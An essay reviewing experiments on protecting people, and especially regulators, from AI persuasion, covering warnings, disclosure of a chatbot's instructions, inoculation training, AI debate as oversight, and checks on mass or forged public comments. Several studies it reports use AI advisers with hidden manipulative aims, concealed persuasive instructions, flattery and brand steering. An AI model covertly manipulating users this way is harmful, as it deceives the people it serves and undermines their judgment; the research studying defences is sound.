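Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to persuade them. Forewarning a commissioner takes almost no effort and leaves her free to read everything, whereas having a lawyer screen her mail takes time and keeps some arguments from her. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans and found that it roughly halved the change in their opinions.

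### One paragraph before the conversation

Some participants read a paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. After at least three exchanges, participants answered the same questions again.

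Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). People who got no warning changed their opinions by an average of 8.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When Orchinik and Rand repeated the analysis in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4).

Half of 8.4 is about 4, not two, so these figures don't match. The researchers averaged the percentages, the points and the unwarned group's movement separately, and each average can weight the topics differently. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning clearly helped, but two points is a small change in any one person's opinion.

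Some of the 8.4 points may be drift rather than persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they hear in between. No group had a neutral conversation to measure this drift. If it was the same with and without the warning, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. But people who had just read about manipulation may have reported less change than they felt, to show that they hadn't been fooled.

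In the second experiment, another group received the general warning and was also told which side the AI would argue. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

### Naming the author or the motive

Lawmakers have mostly favoured a simpler notice telling people that they are dealing with AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to give this notice since August 2026.

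Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages raised support by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Support differed by an estimated 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with an interval of about 2 points either way. Calling the model an expert may have made it more credible, so a plain AI label could reduce persuasion slightly more.

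*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) later compared the two kinds of notice directly. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim.

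Opinion moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the label and the instructions. At least 98% of each group, including the group given no notice, knew that they had talked to an AI, which is probably why the label alone did not reduce persuasion.

Knowing the motive gives a reader a reason to ask what the persuader has left out. People who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and did not end it sooner. Lawyers who questioned the motives behind prejudicial information had a similar effect on mock jurors. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also raised the possibility of a motive, which may be why it worked without naming the AI's side.

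People do object to AI in campaigns, but their objection seems to be different. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to consider a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

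| Change on a seven-point scale | Using AI instead of a human | Aiming to persuade instead of inform |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, United States | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Acceptability, Britain | −0.55 | −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom, United States | +0.19 | +0.87 |
| Perceived threat to freedom, Britain | +0.27 | +0.79 |

Using AI made the campaign about as unacceptable as trying to persuade did, but it made people feel much less threatened than trying to persuade did. They may see AI as an improper way to campaign without becoming more guarded about its arguments. They were no less willing to take part when the contact came from an AI. Participants received no actual messages, so the experiment measures what people think of such campaigns, not whether they resist them.

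The difference between rating a message as persuasive and being persuaded by it may explain some of the mixed results in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research. In one experiment the survey covers, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can give a message a low rating and still be influenced by it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading.

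A notice that reveals the motive also depends on the sponsor being honest. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. An investor who made the same disclosure would lose influence and goodwill that a competitor could keep by hiding its role. An agency can give its panel a general warning without knowing who is behind a message.

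### Forewarning, inoculation and practice

Research on warning people about persuasion long predates AI chatbots. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the experiments in two meta-analyses. Warned people resisted persuasion when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or once they had received the message. When the topic mattered less, a warning could move them towards the persuader's position before the message arrived, perhaps because they didn't want to look gullible later.

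A commissioner who must vote on a model within 60 days should become more resistant to persuasion after a warning. A company director who is warned about lobbying on a minor item she has barely considered might instead start to agree with the lobbyists before hearing from them.

Inoculation adds practice to the warning. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weakened arguments could prepare people to resist stronger ones, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. This would be useful to an agency, which can't predict everything the investor will say.

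Only a few researchers have tried such training against a live AI. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI assistant that tried to steer them at ten points, for instance with flattery or by favouring a brand. Some participants first read a briefing on five manipulative tactics, and some of these also wrote an example of their own. Others instead had an animated dog that barked and showed a warning when software detected a tactic.

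| Protection | Share of steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

The assistant promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the unprotected participants chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the simple warning during the chat. Only this warning was significantly better than no protection. The briefings may also have helped, since each group had just 30 people and the briefings were not significantly worse than the warning. The warning did not increase flagging of manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants never flagged one.

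In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people played the role of a language model in training. They learned how a model predicts words, imitates examples and earns rewards for answers people like. Afterwards, an AI asked them to donate to charity, asked for money for no specific cause, or recommended a hotel. Among 274 participants, those who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched a video on the history of AI. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, and no real money changed hands.

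An interface that labelled the AI's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation produced a larger reduction. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful secret objective. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards that objective, and those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

Before writing each reply, the AI recorded which tactic it would use, and that interface read this record, which no agency would have. When the researchers asked another AI to identify tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A commissioner's staff would also have only the text of the investor's letters.

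None of these experiments measured how long the protection lasted, since participants faced the persuasion within the same session. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people paid less attention to warnings they saw repeatedly, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. A panel warned once at the start of a 60-day review may have forgotten the warning by the last letter, but if every letter carries it, members may stop reading it.

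### Do warnings weaken true arguments too?

A warning may also make people sceptical of honest arguments, as in the invented example of the forged letter. The people whose views shifted half as much may therefore have ignored useful facts too. A better goal is discernment, which means resisting false or manipulative arguments more than sound ones.

Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether warnings help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Their AI argued for some positions and against others, so if a warning had simply made people dislike every proposal, its effects would have roughly cancelled out. But they didn't test whether warnings affected good and bad arguments differently. Trust in AI is a poor substitute for that test, because people can keep trusting AI in general while dismissing a sound argument from the AI they were warned about.

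Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical of news in general. Other reanalyses found instead that such training mostly makes people more likely to call any item false. Even if the favourable result is right, judging a headline is easier than judging a long conversation that mixes a few misleading claims with many true ones.

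*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing discernment in AI conversations. In the study, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden aim in two cases and gave honest help in the other two. For some participants, a second AI, the warden, followed the conversation and privately warned them of suspected manipulation.

The warden cut the dishonest adviser's success rate by 35 percentage points, from 65.4% to 30.4%, and the honest adviser's by 8.6 points. People who had the warden therefore resisted manipulation much more than good advice, but much of that discernment came from the warden, which chose when to warn them. The warden was least reliable when participants had to choose between two job candidates, where it misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In that task, its effect on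 the dishonest adviser's success was not statistically significant.

In another decision, participants chose whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board. The warden reduced the dishonest adviser's success by 38 points, and people with an honest adviser also chose the better strategy more often. The participants were online recruits with an average age of 30 who were only playing the role.

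The tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested seems less selective in its effect. People who took it were less likely to give in to the solicitation for money, but they were also less likely to give to the charity, and the researchers acknowledge that it may build general resistance. Among people who did pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the solicitor. This is only weak evidence of discernment, because it leaves out everyone who refused to pay.

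People are poor at telling good AI advice from bad without help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that was always right 67%.

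Feedback thus made people more discerning, which a general warning may not do. A commissioner rarely gets such feedback, because nobody can tell her the correct decision after each letter. Her staff could offer a partial substitute by checking a sample of the investor's factual claims and telling her how many were true. This would work only for claims that someone can check, and an accurate list can still omit the most important test.

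As in the earlier persuasion experiments, the researchers recruited students or members of the public, not officials or board members. A warning might be less useful to a commissioner reading a signed letter from an investor, since she already knows what he wants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the motive was obvious. A warning is more useful to the commissioner when a staff summary repeats the investor's commentary, but a general warning doesn't identify which sentences came from him.

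## Does hearing both sides at equal length help?

A warning can make a commissioner doubt the investor's case, but an opponent can point out what the investor left out. Courts depend on each side answering the other, usually within a set number of pages or minutes, and an agency could do the same without keeping any argument from its panel. Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement on officials. Psychologists have tested two-sided publicity on mock jurors, and AI researchers have separately tested equal length and two-sided debate.

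### Jurors who read both kinds of news

In the experiments on mixed juries, different jurors had read different news. Ruva, Dickman and Mayes (2014), in *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, instead gave the same person stories that helped the defendant and stories that hurt the defendant. Their mock jurors read eight news stories over 10 to 12 days before judging a case. Some read only harmful stories, some only helpful ones, and some only unrelated ones. Two more groups read both harmful and helpful stories, either alternately or all of one kind first.

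As is usual with one-sided news, people who read only the hostile stories convicted more often than those who read unrelated news, and people who read only the favourable stories convicted less often. Those who read both kinds, in either order, voted much like those who read unrelated news. They also made fewer of the most serious errors in remembering where a fact had come from, though this may be because they remembered different facts from the stories.

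That is a better result than most remedies achieve after exposure, and it required no instruction from a judge. The second set of stories may have made people examine the first more critically, or two biases of similar size may have cancelled out. If the biases cancelled out, the remedy works only when both sides are about equally persuasive. A commissioner who reads a strong letter and a weak reply would still lean towards the letter, and a misleading reply could cancel out a true letter.

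### Who goes first

*Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012), by Ruva, Mayes and colleagues, reports a companion experiment with the same reading schedule, in which order did affect verdicts. Some people again read both kinds of story. While reading, people tended to think the side favoured by the latest story was ahead, but their final verdicts leaned towards what they had read first. Predecisional distortion could explain this. In the 2014 experiment, however, people who read alternating stories gave guilt ratings that leaned towards the most recent ones.

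Other legal research is similarly divided. According to the review in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, most experiments on the order of evidence within a case found that later evidence counted for more, while some found that earlier evidence did. Order can affect professionals too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes a study in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first.

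An AI tool that briefs the panel may have its own order bias. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports that AI models asked which of two messages was more persuasive overwhelmingly chose the second. In debates among AI systems studied in *When Order Matters* (2026), the first speaker had more influence on the group's answer.

Because the results on order are mixed, an agency can't make a hearing fair by always giving one side the last word. It could have both sides file at the same time and let some members read the investor's submission first and others his opponent's. A five-member panel can't split evenly, but it can alternate which side the majority reads first from one case to the next. Staff who use an AI tool to compare submissions can run it twice, with the order reversed the second time, and see whether the answer changes.

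### What happened when AI had to be brief

Hackenburg and colleagues tested something closer to a page limit in their contest between AI and human persuaders. The elite debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In a later round, the researchers gave one version of the AI targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' averages. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The brief version also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, instead of 37.

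The brief AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, as the coached debaters did, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted version. Multiplying reply length by the number of replies suggests that the limits cut the AI's output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350. Cutting the text by more than 80% therefore removed only about 30% of the effect. Limits like these may take away the advantage of whichever side can produce the most text, but they would do much less to help a commissioner who hears only one side.

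These limits are also far tighter than those courts and agencies normally set. Three hundred and fifty words fill less than a page, and a person speaking at an ordinary pace says about 1,500 words in ten minutes. If the agency allowed each side 20 pages, the investor would have room for all 37 claims and many more.

Other features of the study also keep it from being a test of page limits. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. They suggest that long, rapid replies may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. A commissioner reads a written submission at her own pace, so if speed was the problem, a page limit might add little. The participants were also members of the public in live chats, and the software blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared text as a lawyer would. Above all,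 each conversation had only one persuader, so the AI and the debaters never answered each other, although they were equally brief.

Brevity also has drawbacks. People who talked to the brief AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less by a similar margin, while their enjoyment fell by only about half as much. A page limit may remove information that the panel needs. Equal limits can also favour the less honest side, because a false claim about a safety test may take one sentence to make and a page to refute.

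The investor could get around a page limit by paying five organisations to file a submission each. The agency would have to count pages by sponsor, not by signatory, so it would need to know who the sponsor was.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

AI safety researchers have studied what happens when the persuader has an opponent. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time.

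In the best-known early study, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters could consult a text that human judges couldn't see, and the judges answered up to 88% of questions about it correctly. Advisers who argued alone did more harm as they became more capable, because judges agreed with them more often whether the advisers were right or wrong.

Judges in that experiment had little reason to care about the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could question the AI systems and the systems cited sources.

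In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so this experiment comes closest of these to hearing both sides at equal length.

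| Human judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% |
| Those with mainstream beliefs | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| Those with sceptical beliefs | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% and 57.6% | 51.3% and 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped mainly by keeping people from giving up correct answers. Judges whose first answer was correct kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and one adviser could easily be due to chance.

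The improvement in the last row is weak evidence that debate helps, because those judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing and some would have improved just by guessing again. About 90 people read these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Carro and colleagues' other results give debate somewhat more support. People who read a debate before discussing it in a group went from 52% to 63%, although that gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

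### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for an investor, who will argue for release whatever the tests show, but a poor one for the agency's own engineer. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up correct about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. At those rates, an adviser who was right about 70% of the time would have done as well as debate, and a more reliable one would have done better. Debate always gives the wrong answer an advocate, which is a disadvantage if the panel would otherwise have heard only from someone reliable.

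*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic case with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could talk to an AI that was right on three questions in four, and they knew it was right most of the time. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Reading both sides helped when the AI was wrong, but it also made people less willing to follow the AI in general. Their confidence was also a worse guide to their accuracy than the other group's, whereas in the COVID-19 experiment debate made confidence a better guide.

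An agency might therefore want someone to argue against the investor, but not against every finding by its own staff. But it is hard to know whether a staff finding is independent of the investor.

### Where debate failed

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate at reading comprehension. In the successful debates about hidden texts, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Carro and colleagues cite later work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. A rival who has never seen the company's test records may not meet that condition, however well she argues.

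Replacing the human judge with an AI system produces mixed results. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given human-like profiles did better than people, with 78.5% correct after debate. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. An agency that has an AI system weigh the two sides would need to test that particular system first.

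Panel members could also lose the benefit of a debate by discussing it, since bias can spread in deliberation. Carro and colleagues found that discussion neither helped nor hurt. In groups that talked after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining individual answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 46% to 65%. The researchers calculated these votes afterwards from individual answers, so no real panel voted this way. Still, asking commissioners to write down a provisional vote before they talk takes almost no effort.

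### Opponents who don't oppose

The investor could pay for both sides. He might fund a group that wants every AI model banned and supports its case with poor evidence, which would make his own request look moderate. The debate experiments can't show how well judges would detect this, because the researchers gave each debater an answer to defend, and no debater had a reason to lose on purpose.

Even a sincere opponent may have worse tools. Rahman and Carro each used one AI model for both sides, so neither experiment tested a strong debater against a weak one. Equal length might help, since it removed the AI's lead over human debaters, but equal access to AI wouldn't guarantee a fair contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, the best research assistant available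 to someone opposing a new model's release might belong to the company releasing it.

Hearing both sides can also make a wrong compromise look reasonable. Suppose careful testing shows that the model gives dangerous instructions in 8% of trials. The investor says 1%, and an honest opponent says 8%. A commissioner who takes the midpoint settles on 4.5%. If the opponent exaggerates and says 15%, the midpoint is the correct 8%, so a panel that habitually takes the midpoint rewards her for misleading it. The debate experiments avoided this problem by making judges choose between two answers, one of which was correct. A commissioner usually has more than two choices, and one side may be right about the risk while the other is right about the benefit.

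Finally, it is possible that neither side represents the people the decision affects. If the two sides are competing companies whose models both fail a safety test, neither company has a reason to mention that test.

### Appointing an opponent

An agency can supply the missing side. The U.S. Supreme Court sometimes appoints a lawyer to defend a lower court's ruling when neither party will do so. For the five-member panel, an appointed opponent would look for the strongest case against the investor's position. She would get the same number of pages as the investor, comparable AI tools and access to the same test records, and she would have to disclose any funding from companies with a stake in the vote.

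Telling commissioners to treat the investor as an opponent is unlikely to be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Framing the conversation as a debate did not detectably reduce the AI's effect, and belief still fell by about 12 points. Participants had to come up with their own objections to an AI that had many facts ready.

Appointed opponents have weaknesses too. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to be a devil's advocate struggled to argue for views they didn't hold and raised superficial objections. Ideally, then, the opponent would already doubt the case for release. The role can also strain relations with colleagues, which is a reason to choose an outsider rather than a commissioner.

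An AI system can challenge a panel without having to get along with it afterwards. The same paper describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups that were making risk predictions, and improved their decisions under some conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI posted counterarguments after every eight messages in group chats. Each group had three senior members and a junior one, whose reward depended partly on the seniors' opinion of him or her. The junior member therefore had a reason to keep quiet, as a newly appointed commissioner might. With 12 groups of four, the study was too small to detect a modest effect on decisions.

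### Checking each claim

The agency could also check the facts in both submissions before the panel reads them. After their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract each factual claim and search the web for evidence. Participants had been almost unable to notice false claims by themselves, so a fact-check would show a commissioner errors she probably couldn't find by reading carefully.

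The best argument for page limits may be that an agency unable to check every claim in a long submission could probably check every claim in a short one. If a staff member needs half an hour per claim, 37 claims take more than 18 hours and 12 take six. The agency could also require each side to number its claims and attach the evidence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that checking would help. Corrections reversed the effect of an AI that promoted conspiracy theories, and people who learned the right answers became better at telling a reliable AI from an unreliable one. No experiment described here gave a panel a check of every claim and measured whether the panel made better decisions. A web search also can't verify unpublished test results or reveal a failed test that the investor left out. The opponent could find such a test if the agency makes the company hand over all its test records.

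## Do identity checks and limits on private contact work?

An agency needs to know who is behind each submission to enforce a 20-page limit per sponsor or to tell a real public outcry from a purchased one. Fact-checkers can test a claim without knowing who made it. How much identity matters therefore depends on how the agency uses the submissions.

### What an agency owes a comment

A federal agency that proposes a rule must usually invite written data, views and arguments from the public, and must consider any relevant material. If someone challenges the rule, the court will expect the agency to show it answered every comment raising a significant issue. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes these duties in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021).

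The agency has no duty to count comments as votes. A letter that exposes a flaw in a safety test needs an answer, but ten thousand letters that say only "release it" need hardly more of an answer than a single such letter. ACUS left open how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments. Randolph May, one of its senior fellows, endorsed in a separate statement a colleague's warning that commenting is not a "plebiscite". A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform disagrees and argues that agencies should take these expressions of public preference more seriously.

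Legally, then, the investor in the earlier example gains little by flooding a federal docket with forged endorsements. He might do better to file 500 different technical objections to a rule he dislikes, because staff would have to read them all and answer the significant ones. AI makes that tactic easy too, and no identity check would stop it, since he could sign every objection with his own name.

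### Do mass campaigns change rules?

Steven Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at 21 proposed EPA rules, as one of them describes in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). They found the EPA less responsive to these campaigns than to detailed technical comments. The law would lead one to expect this, but the study covers only one agency, which has a large scientific staff.

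Other research suggests that agencies' responses depend on what commenters request. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was substantive. They may have planned some of those changes anyway. Still, a sponsor who can't defeat a rule may be able to get a definition reworded, which is sometimes very valuable.

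Campaigns may also influence agencies indirectly, through members of Congress. For *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* of his study of pressure campaigns, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord used software to group commenters into coalitions, then judged by hand, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. *Chapter 5 Conclusion* reports that members of Congress tended to be more involved when campaigns were larger, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side won more often. Judge-Lord acknowledges that an issue's prominence could drive both the campaign and the politicians' interest. If the indirect effect is real, an agency that ignores a campaign's size may still be influenced by it when members of Congress respond to the campaign and contact the agency.

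In 2022 Balla and colleagues concluded in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* that such comments were not a crisis, and said they knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm. They had interviewed staff at several federal agencies in 2020, before generative AI was in common use, and did not claim that their interviewees were representative. Their conclusion is also limited to federal rulemaking, where staff write the rule and must defend it in court. An elected county commission or a regional air board can vote on its impression of public opinion, so forged comments could do more damage there.

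### Six checks on a submission

Each of the available checks answers a narrow question about a comment, and a sponsor can usually find a way around it.

| Check | What it can show | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation message | Somebody controls the email address | Addresses that the sponsor created |
| Bot test | A person, or a good imitation of one, filled in the form | Hired people, and software that passes the test |
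| Verified account | A real, identified person sent the comment | Real people sending the sponsor's text |
| Duplicate detection | Many comments share their wording | Thousands of rewordings of one argument |
| Sponsor disclosure | Who paid, if the filer is honest | Money routed through a friendly organisation |
| Follow-up of a random sample | Roughly how many of the named senders took part | Forgeries in the names of people who never reply |

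A confirmation email is the cheapest of these checks, but it does nothing if people can skip it. The FCC let commenters skip it during the net neutrality dispute, and the Pew Research Center could confirm that step for only 3% of the comments. Compulsory confirmation would stop a forger who has a stranger's name and address but can't access her email. It would also shut out people without email, unless the agency kept accepting letters.

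Tests meant to block bots work less well than they used to. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues in Zurich built a program that solved every image puzzle they gave it from reCAPTCHA, a widely used test, and AI systems have become much more capable since. The test still hinders someone sending a million comments, but it hardly affects someone who needs a few hundred. Such tests also keep out some real people. When Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested audio versions in 2009, blind participants solved fewer than half on the first attempt.

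Verified accounts give much better evidence of identity, but the checks can turn away genuine users. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal comment website, tested five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, with about 4,000 people taking part. The systems wrongly rejected between roughly 10% and 50% of genuine users, and some did worse for people with darker skin. A bank might tolerate those error rates because its customers will try again, but many people would give up on submitting a comment.

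Compulsory identification would also deter some of the commenters an agency most needs to hear from. An engineer who knows her employer left a failed test out of its application may write only if nobody can trace the letter to her. The agency could check her identity privately and publish the comment without her name, but she would then have to trust its staff and security. An anonymous comment can still point to a document the agency can demand from the company, so its value doesn't depend entirely on who sent it.

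### Finding copies and finding machines

Duplicate detection saves reading, because staff can answer one copy of a form letter instead of 10,000. It works well on the kind of campaign that existed before generative AI, but there seems to be no published error rate for comments that an AI has rewritten one by one. An agency could instead group comments by the argument they make, but sincere people who read the same news story also make the same arguments, so a shared argument isn't evidence of forgery. Timing can be a better clue. In the net neutrality docket, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second on nine separate occasions.

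Software that tries to recognise AI-written text can miss it or wrongly flag human writing. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it recognised only 26% of AI-written passages. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Newer detectors are far better. In a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the best one made almost no mistakes on longer passages.

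However, even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't distinguish a forged comment from one that a man with dyslexia dictated to an AI assistant and then approved. People who write poorly or in a second language perhaps have the most to gain from AI help. A filter that discards AI-written text would exclude their AI-assisted comments but let through forgeries written by a hired copywriter.

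### Asking who paid, and asking the senders

Sponsor disclosure more directly targets what the investor wants to hide. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found evidence of the problem in *Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 study of corporate donations and federal comments. After a company's foundation gave money to a charity, the charity became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to a company's comments when a charity the company had recently funded had commented too. The charities may have agreed with their donors all along, and companies may choose to support groups that are about to comment. But either way, an agency that treats the two comments as independent gives the donor's position too much weight.

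A disclosure rule that applied only to organisations and paid campaigns wouldn't require ordinary people to identify themselves. It would still burden small groups whose donors have reasons to stay private, and speech-rights litigators would probably challenge a broad version.

By writing to a random sample of senders, an agency can check what matters most, whether each person sent the message. The weakness is the low response rate. In Southern California, five of 172 people replied (3%). At that rate, the district would have had to write to about 5,900 people to hear from 172. Telephone calls, or a second and third message, would probably raise the rate. The agency could also tell people when they comment that it may contact them, so that its message doesn't look like a scam.

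### What governments do now

Most of the 17 recommendations that ACUS adopted in 2021 are about managing comments, not rejecting them. ACUS recommends that agencies share software for finding duplicates. Agencies may post one example of a form letter if the totals they report include every copy. They should label comments they know are computer-generated, or store them separately. People should be able to ask an agency to remove a comment sent falsely in their name, or to take their name off it, even after the deadline. A forged comment can contain true information, so an agency might rely on one, but it should disclose this when it publishes the rule.

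ACUS also advised agencies to ask specific questions in their notices. This doesn't reduce commenters' privacy, and it helps when an agency receives a flood of comments, because form letters seldom answer a precise question about test methods. AI can answer such a question, but staff can then check the answer.

When GSA relaunched Regulations.gov in February 2021, it added reCAPTCHA and a separate channel for bulk submissions. Organisations that used the channel had to prove their identity through a commercial service, and GSA could trace a suspicious comment to the organisation that sent it. Individuals could still comment anonymously.

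GSA disabled that bulk channel in August 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). People could still comment directly on the website, but advocacy groups complained that most people have never heard of it and rely on groups to pass their views on. The closure may also have made campaigns harder to trace, because GSA knew which organisation had delivered a comment only if it came through that channel.

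A pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post a single sample with a count of the copies. Within two years, congressional auditors would report on how common computer-generated comments are and what effect they have, which nobody yet knows. A House committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). An earlier version reached the Senate in May 2024 but did not become law (AGORA, *Comment Integrity and Management Act*).

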